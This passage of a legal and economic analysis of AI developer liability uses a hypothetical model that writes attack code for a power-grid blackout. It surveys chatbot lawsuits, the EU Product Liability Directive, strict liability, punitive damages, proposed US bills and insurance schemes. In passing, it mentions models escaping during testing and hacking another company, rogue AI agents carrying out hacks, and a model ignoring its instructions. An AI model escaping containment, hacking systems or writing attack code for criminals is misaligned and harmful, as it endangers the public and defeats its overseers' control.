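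Product liability law applies only to products, which courts have traditionally taken to mean physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guidebook to choose which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product. An AI model resembles both a book and a chart, because it produces text and people use it as a tool.

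In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that the few courts to consider whether software is a product mostly decided it was not, unless it was part of a physical product. Plaintiffs have done better by challenging design features. OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026) describes how this approach grew, including a 2021 appeals ruling that let a suit proceed over a Snapchat speed filter involved in fatal car crashes. Snapchat had invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that plaintiffs in the social media addiction litigation likewise challenged endless scrolling and weak age checks instead of the posts themselves.

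That strategy suits the grid model less well. A plaintiff can criticize endless scrolling without objecting to any particular post, but the harm to the city came from the attack code the model wrote. The victims would have to persuade a court that the model was defective because it would write such code for anyone who asked, and that this was a design choice.

### What the chatbot cases have decided

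The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the negligence and product liability claims. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

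The ruling also covered Google, not only the chatbot's developer, Character.AI. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, the judge found she had adequately alleged that Google had substantially assisted Character.AI and knew of the dangers.

Conway decided only whether the case could continue if Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. No jury tested the allegations. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and several similar suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability and that the terms were undisclosed. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). For the grid model, *Garcia* offers some support for calling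 a hosted service a product, but it doesn't settle whether a developer must pay when a criminal uses the service against somebody else.

*Raine v. OpenAI* has produced less law. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old son, Adam, to kill himself. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A developer sued over the blackout could similarly argue that the attackers were already skilled and determined.

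California's courts have since grouped *Raine* with other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August 2026 the judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)), so a verdict was not close. One of the grouped suits, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, resembles the blackout more than *Raine* does. It concerns a woman killed by her son, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. If it reaches judgment, the court may have to decide what a developer owes someone hurt by one of its users.

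The suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are closer still, because they concern help with a planned crime. In one of them, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

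The parties were still arguing these points in October 2026. A ruling for OpenAI on factual information might not protect the grid model's developer, because finding a new flaw in a utility's software and writing a working attack on it is different from repeating facts that anyone could look up. A ruling that developers have no duty to the victims of their users' crimes would damage the blackout claim much more.

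The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Two of its ten claims are for negligence and two are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, so this case could also produce a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier products fall under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed over whether that directive covered software.

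A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider factors that include the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the examples in the directive's preamble are inattentive machine operators and children, who are very different from criminals attacking a power grid. The victims would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a commercial model to resist requests like the attackers'. If they succeed, the attackers' part in the blackout doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victims.

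The directive helps claimants most with evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements is still undecided.

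Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, where proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. It also generally has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, so a developer can't avoid liability by having done little testing.

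Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used professionally. It excludes property used exclusively for work. The results for the blackout differ noticeably from those under American negligence law.

| Loss in the blackout | US negligence, if the victim proves the case | Revised EU directive, if the model is defective |
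| --- | --- | --- |
| Death in an unheated home | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Burst pipes in a family's house | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Spoiled factory stock | Recoverable | Not covered |
| Four days of lost sales | Usually not recoverable | Not covered |

The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items, at no less than €70 million. The revised directive also drops this option, so a manufacturer could be liable for more after a catastrophe than such a cap would have allowed.

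Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet adopted its bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and victims may have a claim against the state for its delay. People with identical injuries from a cross-border blackout could therefore have different rights for a time.

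### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The factory with spoiled stock would have to sue under a member state's own negligence rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about "high-risk" AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. The claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output caused the damage, so the factory would have had to show that the model caused the blackout. The disclosure rule might also not have covered the grid model, because a general-purpose model isn't automatically a high-risk system.

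The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. It said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states. Critics thought the proposal premature or unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. The Parliament's lead negotiator, Axel Voss, wanted to keep it, partly because companies would otherwise face a different liability regime in each country. The Commission said it would consider whether to propose something else. For now, businesses harmed by an AI model in the EU depend mainly on national law for the standard of care and the means of proving a breach.

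## Deciding whether to make liability stricter

To win damages for the blackout in an American court, the victims have to prove that the developer was careless, largely from records the developer controls. A legislature could drop this requirement by making developers strictly liable, or it could allow larger damages. Gabriel Weil proposes both. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a law review article, names two main gaps in current American law, the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages.

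### How strict liability changes care and release

Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If a developer can pay in full for the harm it causes and courts judge care correctly, it takes the same precautions under either rule. But the rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release a model. A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, so it can ignore the remaining risk. Under strict liability it also pays for any harm that still occurs, and may decide that the release isn't worth it.

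Suppose that releasing the grid model would earn $200 million, and that a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of the $500 billion blackout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The precaution is reasonable because it costs less than the $250 million of expected harm it prevents. Suppose also that the developer could pay for the whole blackout, since poorer developers behave differently. Under negligence, it takes the precaution, releases the model and keeps $100 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $250 million in damages even after taking the precaution, so it doesn't release the model.

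| Developer's assets | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | Releases without the precaution | Releases without the precaution |
| $150 billion | Releases with the precaution | Releases without the precaution |
| $500 billion or more | Releases with the precaution | Doesn't release |

With these figures, strict liability stops the release only if the developer has more than $200 billion. A legislature that adopts strict liability therefore also needs a way to ensure that developers can pay.

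Stopping the release can also be bad for society. If only the developer gained from the model, the release would leave society $150 million worse off. But if utilities used the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and gained $300 million that the developer couldn't charge for, the release would leave society $150 million better off, and strict liability would still prevent it.

The comparison also assumes that courts can recognize carelessness, which is harder with some precautions than others. Victims can point to a test that the developer skipped, but they would struggle to prove that it should have spent another year researching how to make models reliably refuse dangerous requests. Negligence therefore gives the developer little reason to do such research, whereas strict liability gives it a reason to do anything that makes an accident less likely, including things no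 outsider would have thought of.

A developer also has to decide how hard to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse", and notes that society relies heavily on developers to discover their own models' risks. Under negligence, a worrying test result can become evidence that the harm was foreseeable, so a developer may prefer not to run the test. Strict liability weakens this motive because the developer owes the same compensation whether or not it knew of the danger, but some motive remains because a record of the result can still increase punitive damages. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

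### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

Courts could make AI developers strictly liable without a new statute. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), Britain's House of Lords held a mill owner liable when his new reservoir flooded a neighbor's coal mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts later developed a category of "abnormally dangerous" activities. The standard example is blasting with explosives.

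The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that many judges follow, calls for strict liability when an activity meets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains the doctrine with the examples of a dynamite blast and a neighbor's pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

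The case for including it rests mainly on the first condition. As Weil observed, nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so even a careful developer leaves some risk. The people in the unheated homes also had no part in the release and little chance to protect themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, argues that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe on a mass scale, yet its developers face almost none of the accountability that other industries face for far less dangerous activities.

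A developer would reply that care is enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad car near Chicago, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence was the right rule. This argument would succeed if the $100 million precaution removed the grid model's risk entirely. If it only halved the risk, a careful developer would still leave a city with a 1-in-2,000 chance of a $500 billion loss, so the first condition looks satisfied.

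"Common use" is harder to apply, because very few companies train frontier models but many people use them. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats electric wires and gas mains as in common use, even though a single company may run them, because they reach most homes. A court could say the same of a popular hosted model but might decide differently about an experimental model that only a few specialists can use. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the judge defines the activity as using AI or as releasing systems with dangerous abilities.

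Courts have reached different results when a criminal directly caused the harm, as the one who attacked the grid did. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court held that selling handguns was not an ultrahazardous activity, the older name for this category, because the injuries came from what buyers did with the guns. That reasoning would protect a developer whose customer misused its model. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves had broken into an explosives storage site in Alaska and blown it up to hide their theft, and the state's highest court still held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable. An AI developer would resemble those companies more than the gun seller if thieves stole its model's weights or the model escaped during testing.

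These cases leave much to each state's judges, and the doctrine covers only physical harm, so it would not help a shop that only lost four days' sales. A statute could settle both questions and limit strict liability to models with specified dangerous abilities, which would exclude the customer-service chatbot.

### Charging small accidents for the catastrophe they risked

Strict liability still can't make a developer pay more than it has. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, regards this as the central problem, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes to "pull forward" the developer's liability for such a catastrophe. When the developer causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same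 conduct risked. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

The size of the award follows from a simple condition: on average, the developer should pay as much as the uninsurable harm it risks. If it has a chance *C* of causing a compensable accident and paying the award, it expects to pay *C × award*. Setting this equal to the expected catastrophe gives

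*award = (P × H) ÷ C*

where *P* is the probability of the catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do. A 1-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion of harm is an expected $10 million. If the same conduct has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a compensable accident, the award in that accident must be $1 billion, on top of ordinary damages.

The award changes in proportion to the estimated probability of catastrophe, and in inverse proportion to that of the smaller accident.

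| Chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe | Award if the smaller accident has a 1-in-100 chance | Award if it has a 1-in-1,000 chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

For some catastrophic risks, the award would be too large to collect. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more. At $10 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a 1-in-a-million chance of that would be an expected loss of $80 billion. If the developer were charged for that risk only when a smaller accident happened, and that accident had a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the award would have to be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay.

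For the developer with $50 billion, damages could not cover $450 billion of the $500 billion loss, so the uninsurable part of the risk is an expected $450 million. The grid model might also have a 1-in-50 chance of a lesser failure, in which a clumsy attacker uses it to wreck one substation and does $20 million of damage. The award for the substation would be $22.5 billion, which the developer can pay. That raises its expected liability from about $50 million to about $500 million, so the original $100 million precaution, which removes the model's risk entirely, becomes well worth buying.

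#### Estimating a probability that nobody has observed

Critics object that courts can't estimate a 1-in-a-million risk. A jury might learn something from the wrecked substation about how often small failures happen, but very little about the chance of a city-wide blackout. Experts who disagree tenfold about that chance would also disagree tenfold about the award. Weil's general answer to doubts about courts' knowledge is that regulators know little too.

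The substation example suggests that a court's rough estimate can be enough to make a developer take care. An award of about $2.5 billion would make the precaution worthwhile, so the court could underestimate the catastrophe by a factor of nine and the developer would still take the precaution. Overestimates are more worrying. A court that overestimated the risk tenfold would set an award of $225 billion, bankrupting the developer, and the prospect of such awards could stop releases that do more good than harm.

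#### Suppressing the warning instead of the danger

A developer can avoid punitive damages by making the catastrophe less likely or by preventing only the small accidents that lead to awards. Suppose a $5 million patch stopped the model from damaging single substations but did nothing to prevent a coordinated attack. The developer would pay for the patch and skip the $100 million precaution, and its expected damages for the blackout would return to $50 million. The city would be in as much danger as before and would no longer get any warning from small accidents.

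Weil acknowledges this problem and proposes a limit. Courts would award these punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of further reducing the small accidents would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. The substation case would then bring no extra award, because the cheapest remedy was the patch. The developer would have no reason to hide the warning with the patch, which costs far more than the $400,000 it expects to pay for wrecked substations. But it would have no reason to buy the real precaution either, so the limit gives up the deterrent in these cases. The proposal works best where small and large accidents have the same cause, such as a model that ignores its instructions.

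Weil concedes that some catastrophes might give no warning. The formula fails in those cases because, as the chance of a smaller accident approaches zero, the award grows without limit and the chance that a court ever imposes it also approaches zero.

#### The constitutional limit

The US Supreme Court has held that very large punitive awards can violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it struck down a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in ordinary damages, and wrote that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" would be acceptable. The substation award would be 1,125 times the damage. At a ratio of nine to one, the award would fall to $180 million, and the developer would expect to pay $3.6 million for a risk of $450 million.

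Weil considers the limits on punitive damages a defect of current law, but a legislature can't repeal them where they are constitutional. An advocate of larger awards would have to rely on *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million award for $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids juries to punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone in the city is outside the substation's suit. A state could instead collect the money as a statutory penalty. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the Court has not applied the ratio it uses for punitive damages to them.

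### Bills that would change the rule

Lawmakers and officials disagree about whether existing liability law is adequate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws work better than new rules. Weil, whom the article also quoted, warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. For example, the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to software acting on its own.

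The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI. The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines "covered product" as "an artificial intelligence system", which would settle whether a model is a product. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability as claims that developers could face under the bill. A business using the system could also be liable if it modified or misused the system, but it could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent.

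Strict product liability is weaker than strict liability for explosives, because the blackout victims would ordinarily still have to show that the model was defective. Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Leake Andersson, found it unclear whether the administration would support the bill or consider it contrary to its policy of minimizing burdens on developers.

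Two other Senate proposals keep some form of fault. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). For the grid model, this would mainly help settle whether a duty of care existed.

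By October 1, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in response to a series of hacks by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the bill as making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, since it normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Stanciuc describes the test as a failure to put "reasonable limits" on a model's hacking skills, which is closer to negligence. A drafter should choose between the two, because a developer that tested badly but honestly might be negligent without being reckless. At the Senate hearing where Hawley promoted the bill, the Georgetown law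 professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability.

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). The draft would adopt strict liability, making developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties (people who never used the model or agreed to its terms) to sue.

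The December 2026 draft of the SAFE AI Act also concentrates on third parties. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the draft but have not yet introduced it as a bill. Their November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentioned civil penalties and emergency powers but not liability to third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the draft among the two strongest federal AI proposals so far, partly because of its powers to block dangerous models.

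A clause on unintended actions fits a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. It fits the blackout less well because the attackers intended the damage, although the developer did not. The final text should therefore specify whose intention counts. If only the developer's intention counts, the clause covers deliberate misuse by customers. If the user's intention counts too, the blackout victims would have to rely on negligence.

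States could act without Congress. A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, would have let people injured by an AI system sue its developer under strict liability, but it did not pass that year. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and give victims a remedy "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". Not having to prove the absence of human control would help the blackout victims a great deal, since it would no longer matter how closely the attackers had supervised the AI model.

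The model bill would allow class actions, give victims six years to sue after discovering the injury, and void contracts that make someone else cover the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute also offers states a milder alternative that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model.

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Status |
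| --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | When its system is defective | Introduced September 2025, not enacted |
| Trump America AI Act | When it breaches a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | When reckless design leads to hacking | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | When its agents cause harm, even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
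| SAFE AI Act | When its model takes unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | When its frontier model causes catastrophic harm | Model text for states, July 2026 |

### Evidence on care and innovation from other industries

Opponents of these bills argue that stricter liability would slow useful innovation. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), treats this as an open question for AI, though other industries have some experience of the problem.

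The most direct test of strict liability against negligence came in the 1910s, when most American states stopped requiring injured workers to prove their employer negligent and adopted workers' compensation, under which the employer pays a limited amount regardless of fault. Chelius, in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976), found that deaths from machinery fell after the change, but Fishback, in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), found that deaths in coal mines rose. Mine owners could hardly supervise men working alone underground, and the miners, now sure of some compensation, seem to have taken more risks to produce more. Strict liability seems to improve safety when the party that pays also controls the danger.

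Private aircraft provide similar evidence. In 1994 Congress ended most manufacturer liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that planes became less likely to crash once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Most residents of a blacked-out city could do little to protect themselves, but the utility could patch its software. A strict-liability statute should therefore let courts reduce the damages awarded to a utility that ignored known flaws.

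Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Innovation was higher at low and moderate costs, presumably because companies invested in safer designs, and lower at very high costs. At the average level in the sample, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent. The effect of a strict-liability law on innovation would therefore depend heavily on how much developers had to pay, and an award of $22.5 billion for one substation would be at the very high end.

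Liability can harm companies further down the supply chain from the one being sued, as it did with medical implants. Around 1990 the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each device. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that patents on implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents on other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed.

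A frontier developer that sells access to a hosted model is in a better position than DuPont was, because it earns money from each use and can raise its price to cover the risk. A developer that gives away its weights earns little or nothing from each copy, so strict liability could well lead it to stop publishing them. The legislature may want that outcome for the grid model. The same outcome would probably be a loss for a weaker model that thousands of small companies build on, which is another reason to confine strict liability to models with dangerous abilities.

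None of these studies covers accidents as rare and large as the blackout. Employers and aircraft makers see enough accidents to learn what liability costs them, whereas an AI developer might release models for decades without paying for a catastrophe.

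## Making sure damages can be paid

Stricter liability does little if the developer can't pay. The grid model's developer can lose no more than its $50 billion in assets, so its expected loss from the blackout is only $50 million, and it skips the $100 million precaution under either rule. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the Trump administration's preference for liability to lead to conflicts over who pays. A legislature has four main options for making sure damages can be paid. It can make developers buy insurance, make them prove they have enough assets or post a bond, make the industry share the cost, or cap the developer's liability and have the government cover the rest.

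### How each arrangement affects care

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for a possible disaster in advance, through its premiums. An insurer that covered $20 billion of the blackout would expect to pay out $20 million on average, and would charge at least that. If it dropped the charge once the developer took the precaution, the precaution would save the developer $70 million in total, which is still less than it costs. The developer would need $50 billion of cover on top of its own assets before the precaution paid for itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at about $20 billion. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance.)

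If the insurer can't tell whether the developer took the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the extra $20 million saving disappears. For a smaller accident that the policy covers in full, the developer would then have no financial reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard.

An asset requirement avoids that problem because the developer's own money is at stake. A developer with $150 billion would buy the precaution without anyone checking. But the developer with $50 billion couldn't release the model until it raised more capital, however careful it was. Assets can also lose their value when victims need them. Trout notes that much of what AI startups own is intangible or depends on staff who could leave.

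A bond is safer for victims because either a guarantor promises the money or the developer sets it aside. But if keeping $100 billion in reserve cost 2 percent a year, the developer would spend $2 billion a year on a bond meant to encourage it to buy a $100 million precaution. Bonds make more sense for smaller harms. Boomhower found in 2019 that an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas improved environmental outcomes among small firms.

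An industry pool makes other developers pay the damages that the responsible one can't. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a proposal of this kind, in which sharing the damages is meant to make companies monitor one another. Suppose ten developers have $50 billion each, and one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion blackout. The other nine would have to pay the $450 billion it couldn't, so together they expect to lose $450 million and would gain by getting it to buy the precaution. But each of the nine expects to lose only $50 million, so none would pay for the precaution alone. The pool therefore needs a body that can inspect and discipline its members.

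A cap on liability weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm if the developer could have paid more than the cap. A $20 billion cap cuts the developer's expected loss from $50 million to $20 million. The government could restore the incentive by charging a fee based on the risk, but governments find this hard. Trout reports that the US terrorism insurance program charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. Private insurers can do better. Yin, Kunreuther and White found in 2011 that underground fuel tanks leaked over 20 percent less often after one state replaced its public cleanup fund with private insurance.

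| Arrangement | Expected loss the developer avoids by buying the $100 million precaution |
| --- | --- |
| None | $50 million |
| $20 billion of insurance at a flat premium | $50 million |
| $20 billion of insurance priced by risk | $70 million |
| Proof of $150 billion in assets | $150 million |
| Ten-company pool that collects after a disaster | $50 million, plus $450 million for its rivals |
| $20 billion cap with free government cover above it | $20 million |
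| $20 billion cap with government cover priced by risk | $500 million |

Refusing to set up a backstop doesn't entirely solve the problem either, because companies may expect a rescue anyway. Trout argues that an explicit promise can at least be made on the condition that companies buy more private insurance for losses too small to trigger the backstop.

### When an insurer acts as a regulator

An insurer that has to pay for a blackout has good reason to look closely at the grid model. It could require tests on simulated substations, send its own engineers to check the results, charge more if the safeguards were weak, and refuse to cover an open-weight release. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the insurer would check more honestly than an auditor hired by the developer, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong. American car insurers fund crash-test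 ratings for the same reason. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that fire insurers founded the association behind many American fire codes.

But insurers save money by reducing claims, which they can sometimes do without reducing harm, such as by helping clients hide evidence or win lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are skeptical for reasons like these. According to CSIS's summary, their research on cyber insurance found that insurers competed on price, enforced security requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms.

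Trout tries to explain why insurance improves safety in some industries and not in others. Companies must first be taking too little care, for example because they can't pay for the harm, are racing competitors or are overconfident. Insurance has the most to add for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, since customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. The insurer must then reduce the danger by more than the cover itself encourages carelessness. Trout finds this more likely under several conditions:

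- The insurer has a few large corporate clients, which it can afford to inspect individually.
- The policies are large. Industry insiders told Trout that those above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.
- The insurer specializes in the industry, or is a mutual, meaning that its policyholders own it.
- Liability is clear and strict, so that better lawyers are a poor substitute for better safety.

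Insurers do worse when claims arrive decades later, when the law or the technology changes quickly, and when criminals cause the loss.

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI developers considerably safer, but that the market won't achieve this without a mandate. Developers are racing for market share, underinvest in safety research that rivals can copy, and would all suffer if one caused a disaster. Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single mutual insurer. The mandate would bar pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their owner and so leave the risk inside the same company. A broad mandate with low coverage limits would be worse, because it would mostly cover routine risks that the market already handles.

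The argument is more convincing for a model that escapes during testing than for the grid model, because criminals cause the blackout. Trout also finds that the largest technology companies could probably pay for a disaster, but tests them against a liability of $20 billion. A $500 billion blackout could still bankrupt several of them.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The main American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines insurance, an industry pool and a cap on liability for nuclear accidents. Congress wanted utilities to build nuclear reactors, but private insurers had been unwilling to cover them on their own. Congress has renewed the act several times, most recently until the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis (2024).

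| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | The plant's operator, through annual premiums | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | All operators of large reactors, after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion from 95 reactors |
| Above the cap | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives these figures, and the two funded layers add up to $15.5 billion. A possible 5 percent surcharge on the pool would add about $750 million, which probably explains why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total above $16 billion. The statute, as OpenJurist reproduces it, also lets operators meet the first layer with self-insurance or other proof that they can pay.

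Trout explains that Congress phased out the government's promise to cover commercial operators, partly because it could make them careless, and shifted more of the risk to the industry. Victims of an accident whose damages exceed the cap would now depend on a new decision by Congress. CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind both layers, which is closer to the original scheme.

The first layer of insurance gives operators more reason to run their plants safely than the second layer, the shared pool. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. An operator's maximum contribution to the pool is $158 million per reactor however well it runs its plant, so the pool does little to reward care.

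It is hard to show that this made reactors safer. A reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, although the operator had this insurance and Congress had created the pool four years earlier. Trout points out that operators set up an effective body to police one another only after the accident. That body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects and grades plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections in setting premiums.

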